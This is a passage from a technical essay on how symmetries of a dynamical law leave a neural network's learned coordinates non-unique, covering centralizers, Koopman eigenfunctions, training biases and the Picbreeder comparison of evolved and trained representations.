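The position x of a clock's minute hand can be measured in turns, so that 0 and 1 are the same position. If a film of the clock has one frame every 15 minutes, the law from each frame to the next is a quarter turn, x → x + ¼. This law commutes with h(x) = x + 0.02 sin(8πx), and with infinitely many other maps that distort one quarter of the circle and repeat the same distortion on the other three.

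A turn by an irrational fraction α of the circle has far fewer continuous symmetries. Let h be one, and let p(x) = h(x) − x be the amount by which it moves the position x. Then

p(x + α) = h(x + α) − x − α = h(x) + α − x − α = p(x),

so h moves x, x + α, x + 2α and so on by the same amount. When α is irrational, these positions come arbitrarily close to every point on the circle. Since p is continuous, it must be constant, and h is a rotation. Continuity is essential here, because a discontinuous h could move the positions reached from one starting point by one amount and those reached from another by a different amount.

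The formulas for the two turns are equally short. The quarter turn leaves more freedom because it returns every point to its start after four steps, so a film from one starting position shows only four positions.

In practice, the difference between rational and irrational turns is less abrupt. A turn by 1/1000 of the circle also has infinitely many symmetries, but each one must repeat the same distortion in every thousandth of the circle and never reverse direction. Each symmetry therefore differs from a single rotation by less than a thousandth of a turn at every point.

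### Repeated eigenvalues

Let the state be four numbers, and let the law multiply them by λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and λ₄, so that the law is a diagonal matrix F. A matrix A commutes with F if AF = FA. The entry in row i and column j is aᵢⱼλⱼ in AF and λᵢaᵢⱼ in FA. These are equal only if aᵢⱼ = 0 or λᵢ = λⱼ, so a matrix that commutes with F can mix two coordinates only if the law scales them by the same factor.

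| Factors in the law | Free entries in A |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 | 8 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 4 |

The linear symmetries of a law are the invertible matrices that commute with it. If the law scales all four directions by the same factor, every 4×4 matrix commutes with it. These matrices form a 16-dimensional space, and any mixture of the four quantities obeys the same law as the quantities themselves. If the four factors are all different, the commuting matrices form a 4-dimensional space and can only rescale each coordinate separately. In general, each group of k equal factors contributes k² free entries.

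Martini and colleagues suggest comparing learned states by diagonalising the linear part of each model's law and sorting the coordinates by eigenvalue. This would align two models, except for the scale of each coordinate, if each model's eigenvalues are all different. If some are equal, sorting does not determine which mixture of the corresponding coordinates to use.

### Relabelling the numbers modulo 113

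Discrete laws have symmetries too. Addition modulo 113 adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeps the remainder after division by 113. An invertible relabelling h preserves this law if h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b), with both sums taken modulo 113. Every number is a sum of ones, so if h(1) = k, then h(x) = kx modulo 113. k cannot be 0, because all the numbers would then share a label. Every k from 1 to 112 works, because 113 is prime and multiplication by k can therefore be undone, so the law has 112 symmetries.

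With k = 3, for example, 50 and 70 receive the labels 37 and 97, which add up to 21 modulo 113. The correct answer, 7, also has the label 21. The law excludes almost all of the more than 10¹⁸⁴ ways to permute 113 labels, but two networks that add perfectly could still arrange the numbers in different orders.

The law "add 1 modulo 113" has 113 symmetries, the shifts x + c. The symmetries of the other law are multiplications by k, which all leave 0 in place. The only shift that leaves 0 in place is the shift by zero, so the identity is the only symmetry the two laws share.

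### The halving dot, near the wall and away from it

For the halving dot, changing the unit of length gives a symmetry cz for every positive c. If h is differentiable at zero, there are no others. A symmetry satisfies h(z/2) = h(z)/2, and setting z = 0 gives h(0) = 0. Applying the equation n times gives h(z/2ⁿ) = h(z)/2ⁿ, and therefore

h(z)/z = h(z/2ⁿ)/(z/2ⁿ).

The right-hand side is the average slope of h between 0 and z/2ⁿ. As n grows, this average approaches h′(0), the slope at zero. The left-hand side does not depend on n, so it must equal h′(0), which gives h(z) = h′(0)z. Farinelli (2012), in *Conjugacy classes of diffeomorphisms of the interval in C¹-regularity*, states the same result for every law that scales a half-line.

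The proof uses differentiability only at zero. Without that condition, the freedom of the drifting dot returns, because log₂ z turns halving into a drift of −1 per step. Bending log₂ z as before and converting back to a distance gives

h(z) = z · 2^(0.1 sin(2π log₂ z)).

This map leaves 8, 4, 2 and 1 unchanged. When a dot's position halves from 2.378 to 1.189 to 0.595 centimetres, its stored value also halves, from 2.549 to 1.275 to 0.637. The map is continuous and invertible even at zero, but it has no slope at zero because h(z)/z keeps swinging between 0.93 and 1.07 as z shrinks.

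Requiring the encoder to be smooth rules out these extra maps only if the film shows the dot getting arbitrarily close to the wall. If the film stops when the dot is 1 centimetre away, an encoder can use the bent coordinate at every distance in the film and straighten it out smoothly below 1 centimetre, where there are no frames to fit.

How much freedom is left depends on how close the dot gets. Suppose h(0) = 0, the slope of h changes by at most K per centimetre, and the film follows the dot down to a distance d. Between d and 2d, the ratio h(z)/z differs from the slope at zero by at most Kd. Repeatedly halving any larger distance brings it into this range without changing the ratio, so the same bound holds throughout the film. If the film follows the dot for one more step, d halves and so does the bound.

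A similar result holds for nonlinear laws. Farinelli describes a lemma of Nancy Kopell about laws that move every point of a half-line towards zero. If the law is twice continuously differentiable, a continuously differentiable symmetry that leaves even one point other than zero in place must be the identity. Knowing the distance in one frame therefore fixes the distances in all the others, just as one measurement fixes the unit for the halving dot.

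### Requiring the law to be linear

Researchers who do not know the law can still require it to be linear in the model's coordinates. A Koopman eigenfunction is a function φ of the state x that the law F multiplies by a constant λ, so φ(F(x)) = λφ(x). If every coordinate in the model is a Koopman eigenfunction, the model's law is a diagonal matrix, even when the original system is nonlinear.

This requirement does not fix the coordinates either. Budišić, Mohr and Mezić (2012), in *Applied Koopmanism*, prove that the product of two eigenfunctions is another eigenfunction:

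φ₁(F(x)) φ₂(F(x)) = λ₁λ₂ φ₁(x) φ₂(x).

By the same reasoning, each step multiplies φᵖ by the constant λᵖ. For the halving dot, this gives the powers of z. With two quantities, products can also mix them. Suppose each step multiplies z₁ by 0.9 and z₂ by 0.5. A model can store z₁ and z₁z₂, which are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.45. If the state moves from (4, 2) to (3.6, 1), the stored pair moves from (4, 8) to (3.6, 3.6). The law is still linear and diagonal, and dividing the second stored number by the first recovers z₂ as long as z₁ is not zero, but the second number depends on both quantities.

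According to *Koopman Operator, Geometry, and Learning* (2020), adding products of eigenfunctions to one linear representation produces many larger ones. Limiting the model to two numbers would rule out these larger representations, but z₁z₂ could still replace z₂. Such products can also be useful. *On the algebra of Koopman eigenfunctions and on some of their infinities* (2026) generates a large set of eigenfunctions by multiplying a few known ones together.

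Another possible remedy is to specify the constant λ. *Latent Modes of Nonlinear Flows* (2021) shows that along one continuous trajectory, an eigenfunction is unique once its eigenvalue and starting value are known. These two values are not enough when the data are separate frames. For the halving dot, the bent coordinate is a Koopman eigenfunction with λ = ½, just as z is, and it can have the same starting value as z.

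Smoothness at an equilibrium removes most of this ambiguity, as it did for the halving dot. The product z₁z₂ has zero slope in every direction at (0, 0), so it cannot replace z₂ in a diffeomorphism there. *Existence and uniqueness of global Koopman eigenfunctions* (Kvalheim and Revzen, 2019) covers coordinates that make the law linear throughout the region from which every trajectory converges to a stable equilibrium. If these coordinates are infinitely differentiable, their derivative at the equilibrium determines them everywhere in the region. Any two such coordinate systems therefore differ only by a linear map.

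The theorem requires the law to have no resonance, meaning that no eigenvalue at the equilibrium equals a product of two or more eigenvalues, with repeats allowed. For coordinates with only k continuous derivatives, it also requires the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues, raised to the power k, to be smaller than the smallest absolute value.

A simple law can easily fail the first condition. Suppose each step multiplies z₁ by ½ and z₂ by ¼. Since ¼ = (½)², the law has a resonance, and it commutes with the smooth nonlinear map (z₁, z₂) ↦ (z₁, z₂ + z₁²). For example, the law takes the state (4, 2) to (2, 0.5). The map recodes these states as (4, 18) and (2, 4.5), and the same law takes the first to the second. If each step multiplied z₂ by 0.26 instead, there would be no resonance, and every infinitely differentiable symmetry would be linear.

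### A short formula with almost no freedom

A law with a short formula can still leave little freedom. For example, the only continuous invertible symmetry of the law F(x) = 4x(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1, is the identity.

To prove this, let h be such a symmetry. A continuous invertible map of an interval sends endpoints to endpoints, so h(0) is 0 or 1. A symmetry also sends fixed points to fixed points, and the fixed points of F are 0 and ¾. Therefore h(0) = 0, and h is increasing.

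The states that reach 0 within n steps are 0 and 1 for n = 1, and 0, ½ and 1 for n = 2. For n = 3, they also include 0.146 and 0.854. If x reaches 0 within n steps, so does h(x), because Fⁿ(h(x)) = h(Fⁿ(x)) = h(0) = 0. So h maps this finite set to itself. Because h is increasing, it keeps the members in order, so it must leave each one where it is.

Such states lie arbitrarily close to every point of the interval, which we can see by substituting x = sin² θ. The law then doubles the angle, since 4 sin² θ cos² θ = sin² 2θ. The states that reach 0 within n steps are therefore sin²(kπ/2ⁿ) for k from 0 to 2ⁿ⁻¹, and the gaps between them shrink to zero as n grows. Because h is continuous and fixes all these states, it fixes every state and is therefore the identity.

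Many non-invertible maps commute with this law. One is x(3 − 4x)², which triples the angle θ. The law 4x(1 − x) is conjugate to the tent map, 1 − |1 − 2x|. Plakhotnyk (2018), in *Piecewise linear unimodal maps with non-trivial continuous piecewise linear commutator*, reports that the continuous maps of the interval onto itself that commute with the tent map are exactly the zigzags with 1, 2, 3 or more straight segments. The only invertible one is the zigzag with one segment, which is the identity. The others send different states to the same number, so they cannot be changes of coordinates.

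It is also easy to construct a law with a long formula that leaves a lot of freedom. If s is a symmetry of F, then h ∘ s ∘ h⁻¹ is a symmetry of the conjugate law h ∘ F ∘ h⁻¹, so conjugate laws have equally many symmetries. For example, storing z + z³ instead of z turns "halve" into a formula with nested roots but leaves the number of symmetries unchanged. A change of coordinates can therefore change the length of the formula without changing the amount of symmetry. Simple laws often leave more freedom because many of them treat different states or directions alike.

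### How common symmetry is

An invertible law F always has some symmetries, because it commutes with its own powers (F, F², F⁻¹ and so on). For the halving dot, this means an encoder can store the dot's distance one step later. Mathematicians call a centralizer trivial if it contains only these powers.

Kopell showed in 1970 that trivial centralizers are common for laws on an interval that leave only its two ends in place. According to Farinelli, smoothness at one end restricts the symmetries to a family with one adjustable number, as it does for the halving dot. Smoothness at the other end restricts them to a second such family. A symmetry must belong to both families, and for most laws of this type, the two share only the powers of the law.

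Bonatti, Crovisier and Wilkinson (2008), in *The C1 generic diffeomorphism has trivial centralizer*, proved a much more general theorem. The state space can be any closed, connected smooth manifold, meaning a smooth space in one piece, of finite extent and without edges, such as a circle, a sphere or the surface of a doughnut. The laws are its C¹ diffeomorphisms, the invertible maps from the space to itself with continuous first derivatives in both directions. Two laws are close if both their values and first derivatives are close. The theorem states that a generic law f commutes with no C¹ diffeomorphism except its own powers fⁿ. In the linear case, by contrast, Bonatti and colleagues note that a generic n × n matrix commutes with an n-dimensional space of matrices.

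*The centralizer of a C1 generic diffeomorphism is trivial* (2007) announces the result and outlines the proof. Suppose g commutes with f, and that g and its inverse stretch distances by at most a factor K. Then for every n, the factors by which fⁿ changes small volumes near x and near g(x) differ by at most a factor of K²ᵈ, where d is the dimension of the space. Bonatti and colleagues show that, for a generic f, there are states throughout much of the space whose factors differ without limit from those of any state on another trajectory. So g must move each of these states some number of steps along its own trajectory. A further small adjustment to f makes the derivatives of fⁿ large somewhere along every trajectory that does not repeat. This limits the number of steps, and it follows that the number is the same everywhere.

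Here "generic" means that the laws with trivial centralizers contain a residual set, one that includes the intersection of countably many open dense sets. Every law therefore has laws with trivial centralizers arbitrarily close to it. But a residual set can have probability zero, and symmetric laws can also be arbitrarily close to every law. *Centralizers of C^1-generic diffeomorphisms*, by the same three mathematicians, shows this on the circle for laws with a continuous family of symmetries. For laws with two or more continuous derivatives, the 2008 paper lists a complete answer only for the circle, and partial results in higher dimensions.

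Physical systems are often exceptions to the theorem. A law that advances a differential equation by one second commutes with advancing it by any other length of time, so its centralizer is never trivial. A frictionless pendulum has many more symmetries. Its energy E stays constant, so for any smooth function τ, the law commutes with the map that advances each state by τ(E) seconds. An encoder could store the pendulum's state a tenth of a second ahead for gentle swings and half a second ahead for vigorous ones, and the law in the encoder's coordinates would be exactly the true law.

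Friction makes the pendulum's equation longer and removes nearly all of this freedom. With light friction, almost every motion ends with the pendulum hanging at rest, where the law has a pair of complex eigenvalues and no resonance. By Kvalheim and Revzen's theorem, the slopes of an infinitely differentiable symmetry at that state determine the whole symmetry. Those slopes form a 2 × 2 matrix that must commute with the law's matrix of slopes there, which leaves at most two adjustable numbers.

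## What decides the representation when the objective is indifferent

Researchers can add a penalty on complicated laws to the training objective, but most objectives score only the predictions. A short argument suggests that a network trained on such an objective has no reason to find the simplest coordinates:

1. Many coordinate systems reach the same lowest loss.
2. The loss gives no signal that favours one of them over another.
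3. The choice therefore depends on the initial weights, the architecture, the optimiser, noise and regularisation.
4. None of these measures how short the transition law is.

If all four claims hold, a network that stores the simplest coordinates does so by coincidence. The proof that recoding leaves every prediction unchanged establishes claim 1 for any network flexible enough to compute the recoded parts, but the other three claims need more care.

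### Two weights whose product is 1

The smallest network with a hidden representation has two weights. It multiplies the input x by w₁ to get a hidden number, then multiplies that by w₂ to get the output. Suppose the output should equal the input, so the loss is ½(w₂w₁ − 1)². Every pair of weights (w₁, w₂) = (a, 1/a) has zero loss. The hidden number is ax, so choosing a amounts to choosing a unit of measurement.

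The loss has the same value at all these pairs but rises more steeply around some than others. Its second derivative in the steepest direction is a² + 1/a², which is 2 at a = 1 and about 100 at a = 10. This curvature affects gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights downhill by the slope times a learning rate η. Near a minimum, each step multiplies an error in the steepest direction by 1 − η(a² + 1/a²). With η = 0.5, gradient descent can settle at a = 1.5 but not at a = 2, where each step multiplies the size of the error by 1.125. So claim 2 is true of the loss's value at the minima but not of its shape around them.

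The starting weights matter too. If the steps are very small, the weights change at the rates

dw₁/dt = (1 − w₂w₁)w₂, dw₂/dt = (1 − w₂w₁)w₁.

The product of w₁ and its rate of change equals the product of w₂ and its rate of change, so w₁² − w₂² stays constant during training. A network that starts at (w₁, w₂) = (0.1, 0.1) ends at (1, 1), and one that starts at (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49). Both fit perfectly, but the second network stores a number about twice as large.

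Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, adds (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss. Among the pairs (a, 1/a), the sum of squares a² + 1/a² is smallest when |a| = 1. The penalty also shrinks the product, so at the exact minimum both weights have absolute value √(1 − λ), slightly below 1. Weight decay does not determine the sign of a, since (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same loss and penalty.

Random noise in the weights has a similar effect. If each weight receives independent noise with variance σ², the average squared error at (a, 1/a) is σ²(a² + 1/a²) + σ⁴, which is also smallest when |a| = 1. Noise in the input does not have this effect, because the network multiplies it by w₂w₁, which is 1 for every pair.

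These influences set the size of the hidden number, and none of them involves a transition law. To see what can happen with one, suppose a model predicts the halving dot's next distance from its current one by multiplying it by e in the encoder, f in the law and d in the decoder. Perfect prediction requires dfe = ½. Weak weight decay then makes all three weights about 0.794 in absolute value, the cube root of ½, which spreads the halving evenly over the three parts. If the model must also predict two steps ahead by applying its law twice, then df²e = ¼, so f must be ½. The two-step prediction therefore determines the law, and weight decay affects only how the remaining factor, de = 1, is split between the encoder and decoder.

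### Which solutions fix the similarities

With many hidden units, the freedom includes much more than a unit of measurement. Braun and colleagues, who hid an elephant in the hidden layer of a linear network, also worked out what would prevent this. Their network computes W₂W₁x, and its hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower. Weights reach the lowest training error exactly when

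W₂W₁Σₓₓ = Σᵧₓ,

where Σₓₓ is the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs and Σᵧₓ is the average of yxᵀ, with y the target for x.

Braun and colleagues single out four types of solution. In the table, X is the matrix of all training inputs, so W₁X contains their hidden representations. The size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, and the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their hidden representations.

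| Type of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Similarities between hidden representations |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of W₁X plus size of W₂ | Determined by the data |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Determined by the data |

Recoding the hidden layer by an invertible matrix Q, and undoing this in W₂, leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged, so minimising the size of the product does not constrain Q. Minimising the total size of the separate factors does constrain it, because if Q stretches the hidden representations in some direction, W₂ must shrink in that direction by the same factor, and only one amount of stretching gives the smallest total. Rotations and reflections change neither factor's size, so they remain unconstrained. They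 also preserve every dot product between hidden representations, so the similarities are unique even though the hidden values are not.

The minimum-norm solutions also discard any part of the training inputs that does not help predict the target. General linear and least-squares solutions can carry this irrelevant information into the hidden layer and cancel it in W₂.

Braun and colleagues illustrate the difference with their hierarchy task, in which each of 16 items has a random input vector and 31 targets that give its position in the hierarchy. In a minimum representation-norm solution, items closer together in the hierarchy have more similar hidden representations. In a minimum weight-norm solution, the similarities also reflect the statistics of the random inputs. The two types of solution coincide when the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, with unit variance). Otherwise, the similarities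 depend on which norm the solution minimises as well as on the data.

### Three kinds of robustness

Networks might be expected to need orderly representations in order to work well, but Braun and colleagues show that this depends on what "well" means. If each input receives independent noise with variance σ², the expected loss of an optimal network is

½σ²‖W₂W₁‖² + a constant,

where ‖ ‖² is the size of a matrix. This depends only on the product, so the least-squares solutions minimise it, including those with elephants in their hidden layers.

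A linear network's error on new data also depends only on the product of its weight matrices. Braun and colleagues looked for the solutions of the original task with the lowest error on a second dataset, and found that these still allow almost arbitrary hidden representations. Low generalisation error is therefore no evidence that a linear network's hidden similarities reflect its task.

Noise in the weights is different. With the noise variances suitably scaled, the expected loss over P training examples is

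(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + a constant)/2P.

Noise in W₂ multiplies the hidden representations, so larger representations lead to larger errors. Noise in W₁ passes through W₂, so larger output weights also increase the error. Only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the total error from both sources, and these solutions all have the same similarities between hidden representations.

Braun and colleagues suggest that the need to tolerate noisy weights could explain why different networks, and perhaps brains, often have similar representations. They present this as an inductive bias rather than a general principle. Their theorems describe the best solutions by each standard but don't show that any particular optimiser reaches them.

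The type of solution also affects comparisons between networks. Braun and colleagues let weights drift randomly among the solutions of a small regression task, then used linear regression to predict one network's hidden representations from another's. The accuracy of these predictions depended mainly on the types of solution, and less on whether the networks computed the same function. As the weights drifted, a linear decoder fitted to a network's initial representation soon failed, although the network's output stayed correct.

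They then tested whether the same ideas apply to nonlinear networks. Starting from small weights, they trained networks with 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden rectified linear units and 10 outputs to recognise handwritten digits in 50,000 MNIST images for 30 epochs (passes through the data). In one trained network, they adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. The output scores behind each prediction could still change, so this is a weaker condition than preserving the function.

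In a stricter test, they started from eight random initialisations and altered each trained network in four ways that left its outputs on the training data exactly as they were:

- They multiplied the weights into each hidden unit by a constant and divided the weights out of it by the same constant.
- They added hidden units with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights.
- They duplicated each hidden unit and halved the outgoing weights of both copies.
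- They changed input weights in directions that never occur in the training images.

Without noise, none of these changes increased the test error. Input noise harmed only the networks with altered weights in unused input directions, because the noise had components in those directions. Weight noise harmed the other three kinds of altered network more than it harmed the original network. For example, once noise makes the zero outgoing weights non-zero, the added units start to disturb the output. The harm was smaller with duplicated units because some of their noise averaged out. The pattern resembles the linear theory, but the four changes do not cover every way a nonlinear network can represent the same function.

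### Simple functions and simple parts

Neural networks can favour simple functions, as many researchers believe they do, even when the training objective has no penalty for complexity. Consider a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, about 55% of draws give a unit whose output is the same for all inputs. Only about 1.5% give a unit that outputs 1 exactly when both inputs are 1. If training tends to find functions that many weight settings compute, it will tend to find simple ones.

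This preference applies to the function from inputs to outputs. Models that store z, log₂ z or z + z³ for the halving dot compute the same function from one frame to the next, so the preference cannot determine which of these models training produces.

However, the encoder, law and decoder are functions too. If each has its own weights, the fraction of weight settings that gives a particular combination of the three is the product of their separate fractions (counting functions as the same if they agree to within some small error). Recoding can change all three fractions. Taking minus the logarithm of each fraction turns the product into a sum, and the bias favours the combination with the smallest sum. The law's complexity could therefore influence the result, so claim 4 is too strong.

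But the representation with the lowest total complexity need not have the simplest law. Suppose a camera films a dot moving directly away from it at 1 metre per step, and the dot's apparent size is s = 1/z, where z is its distance in metres. Starting from 1 metre, the sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The model receives the current size and must predict the next one. Counting arithmetic operations gives a rough measure of complexity.

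| Part of the model | If it stores distance z | If it stores size s |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | z = 1/s | copy s |
| Law | z + 1 | s/(1 + s) |
| Decoder | s = 1/z | copy s |
| Operations | 3 | 2 |

Storing the distance gives a simpler law, but converting from size to distance and back adds more complexity than the simpler law removes. This is also true if we measure complexity by the number of curved functions, which a network of rectified linear units can only approximate. The distance model uses two, 1/s and 1/z, while the size model uses only s/(1 + s). The function 1/s also curves more sharply. As s goes from 0.1 to 1, its slope changes from −100 to −1, while the slope of s/(1 + s) changes only from about 0.83 to 0.25.

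The result would reverse if a laser measured the distance directly, because storing z would then take one operation and storing 1/z would take more. Minimising total computation therefore favours coordinates that are easy to compute from the sensor's readings, whether or not they simplify the law.

The length of the forecast could also matter. Predicting the frame n steps ahead takes n + 2 operations with the distance and 2n with the size, so the distance needs fewer when n is greater than 2. But these totals include the law every time the model uses it. A model that reuses the same law at every step stores its weights only once, so they count once toward weight decay and the fraction of weight settings, however long the forecast.

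### Why some axes are special

In a linear network, all directions in the hidden space are equivalent. If we rotate the initial hidden representation and compensate in the next layer, gradient descent follows a rotated version of its original path. When the initial weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, all rotations of the initial representation are equally likely, so all rotations of the learned representation are too. Weight decay does not change this, because rotations preserve the sum of the squared weights. A particular quantity is therefore no more likely to line up with a single hidden unit than with any other direction.

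Rectified linear units break this symmetry because each one acts on a single coordinate, replacing negative values with zero. They turn the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0), which becomes about (0.71, 0.71) after a 45-degree anticlockwise rotation. If we rotate first, the pair becomes about (1.41, 0), and the units leave it unchanged. Because the two orders give different results, rotating the inputs to a layer of these units generally can't be undone by rotating its outputs back. Reordering the inputs, or rescaling each one by a positive factor, can still be undone after the layer.

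A layer without these units has no such restriction. For example, many models put a purely linear layer between the encoder and the transition law, and any invertible linear recoding can be applied there without changing what the model computes, if the neighbouring weights compensate. So preferred axes in the encoder's hidden layers do not imply that the state passed to the law has preferred axes too.

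The optimiser can favour particular axes even when the objective does not. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, if the gradient is (3, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1, ordinary gradient descent changes the weights by (−0.3, −0.1), while Adam changes them by (−0.1, −0.1). If we rotate the axes so that the whole gradient lies along one of them, Adam moves along that axis, which in the original coordinates is the direction of (−3, −1). Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of ordinary gradient descent.

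Rectification and Adam's rescaling can determine which directions in the hidden space are special, but not which quantities those directions represent. For the receding dot, a unit could represent the distance, the size or something else, and neither mechanism selects among these based on the resulting laws.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares real networks that have almost identical outputs but very different representations. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A user chose the most interesting of 15 images, and a program then changed the networks that had generated the chosen images to produce the next 15. The search had no fixed target, because users chose what interested them and could continue from images that others had published.

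Each network draws one image. It takes a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Using a hidden unit's activation at each pixel as that pixel's brightness also gives a picture of what the unit does.

Kumar and colleagues studied evolved networks that draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They rearranged each network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same layered architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce a 256 × 256 version of the image. Training ran for 100,000 steps with a squared-error loss, using all the pixels at each step. The resulting skull looked the same as the original.

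The hidden units of the evolved and trained skull networks differed. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted through the later ones, and different units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only in the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the image.

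Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that separate parts of the network do the same job, such as drawing the two sides of the skull, and "entangled" means that unrelated features interfere with one another. For example, changing the size of the apple also changed its stem. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

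The trained skull network is unlikely to have the same orderly features as the evolved one, merely rotated so that they are spread across its units. Kumar and colleagues tested this in two ways. They redrew each layer along its principal components, the uncorrelated directions in which its activations vary most, and the trained network looked slightly more organised but still far less so than the evolved one. They also changed weights along random directions instead of one at a time, and the trained network still produced distortions while the evolved one produced meaningful changes. A nonlinear recoding might still relate the two representations. Networks with only rectified linear units gave similarly disorganised results, so the unusual mixture of activation functions in Picbreeder was not the cause.

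The skull's history suggests how its symmetry arose. Its ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th iterations, well before they looked like a skull. A unit that computes a bell curve of the horizontal position gives the same value on both sides of the image, so any later unit that depends on it instead of the position itself is also symmetric. The network trained by gradient descent on the finished image had no earlier stage at which symmetry was the main thing to learn.

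This supports the claim that the route taken by training affects the representation even when the loss is the same, but the comparison covers only three images and relies mostly on looking at pictures of hidden units. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to show, though they tried to present both networks at their best and released all the others. The evolved networks also produced the images that gradient descent had to copy, so each target was certain to have an orderly solution within the architecture, which a photograph might not have.

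The comparison also does not isolate gradient descent as the cause. Kumar and colleagues report an earlier experiment that ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm without human guidance, with a Picbreeder image as a fixed target. The resulting networks had considerably more units and connections than the originals, so Kumar and colleagues suspect that pursuing a fixed objective matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. They do not claim that Picbreeder's search is a better way to train networks.

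They also suggest that large language models have fractured representations. In one example, GPT-3 correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten, in all three trials of each question. GPT-4 answered both correctly. GPT-3's errors are consistent with separate mechanisms for counting different objects, but they are indirect evidence. Correct answers don't show that the mechanisms have merged, because networks can differ internally and still give the same output, as the skull networks do.

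### Whether gradient descent can find orderly representations

Later experiments suggest the architecture accounts for part of the difference. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the special wiring of an evolved network, gave its other weights new random values and retrained it with Adam. Many hidden units became symmetric, but training never recovered the original network. They also repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer and retrained the rest. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units showed clearer, more symmetric patterns.

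To measure this organisation, Do and colleagues changed each non-zero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the image still showed, say, a skull. The score was the fraction of weights for which it did. With the same number of weights, three standard pruning methods scored 0 on all three images, while removing similar units gave scores of at least 0.05. For each image, the score peaked at an intermediate network depth. The measure is imperfect because a weight that barely affects the image passes whether or not it controls anything meaningful.

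Human judgement may not be essential to the search either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models chose the images. Changing the weights of one resulting network, which generates an image of a skull, altered the image fairly smoothly, and most of the altered images still looked like skulls. But its weights did not separately control features such as the eyes and mouth, so it fell somewhere between the evolved and trained networks that Kumar and colleagues compared.

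Another approach keeps gradient descent but changes the objective. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's hidden activations, and rewarded the main network for activations that were easy to reconstruct. This produced more regular hidden units in a network that drew the butterfly. They also tested it on division modulo 97, where a network can fit its training examples long before it answers new ones correctly. With weight decay, adding the reward cut the median number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy on new examples by a factor of about 12. Sheppard and colleagues note that weight decay is known to speed up this delayed generalisation, but that networks can generalise late without it, even while their weights are growing. Small weights are therefore not the only way to reach a representation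 that generalises.

Orderly representations can also affect what happens when training continues. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied networks that compute |x|, the absolute value of x. They built one by hand from the identity

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

so that a single later weight could change the slope on both sides of zero. They compared it with networks of the same size, four layers of 20 rectified linear units, that had learned |x| by gradient descent.

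They then trained each network on non-negative inputs only for 20 cycles, gradually changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back in each cycle. Afterwards, the hand-built network was much more accurate than the trained ones on negative inputs, which were absent from the cycles. This advantage depended on changing the slope in small steps, and it disappeared when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which does not share the symmetry of |x|.

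The Picbreeder networks also forgot less than trained ones over 30 similar cycles. Adding spare units to every layer of a Picbreeder network made it forget more, even though the units initially had almost no effect on its output. This suggests that unused capacity gives gradient descent more ways to fit new data without preserving the existing organisation.

Forgetting is better evidence of entanglement than of fracture. A network that computed |x| with completely separate weights for positive and negative inputs would be fractured, because it would not use the function's symmetry. But training it on positive inputs would not change the weights for negative inputs, so it would not forget anything there.

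Even an orderly representation need not be unique. Lehman and Stanley point out that |x| matches a repeating triangle wave between −1 and 1. If two networks were trained on data from that interval, one could represent it as two straight lines with an adjustable slope, and the other as a wave with an adjustable frequency. Both representations would be well organised and fit every training example, but they would disagree at x = 2, where |x| is 2 and the wave is 0.

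## Assumptions under which a learned state is unique

The path training takes can determine which of several equally well-fitting representations is learned, but it doesn't guarantee a particular result. A guarantee requires assumptions about both the objective and how the data are generated. Several theorems provide such guarantees, but most rely on randomness in how the state changes, which the halving dot lacks.

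### Why independence is not enough

If latent variables are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one reveals nothing about the others, linear independent component analysis can recover them from a linear mixture as long as they are not Gaussian. This guarantee does not hold if the mixture can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions when the mixing function is unrestricted.

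One way to construct another solution uses the rotational symmetry of a round Gaussian cloud. Suppose two independent dials each point to a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, and they now read 0.9 and 0.5.

1. Turn each reading into a Gaussian variable, by replacing it with the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with that probability. This gives (1.28, 0).
2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which gives (0.91, 0.91).
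3. Turn each number back into a probability, which gives (0.82, 0.82).

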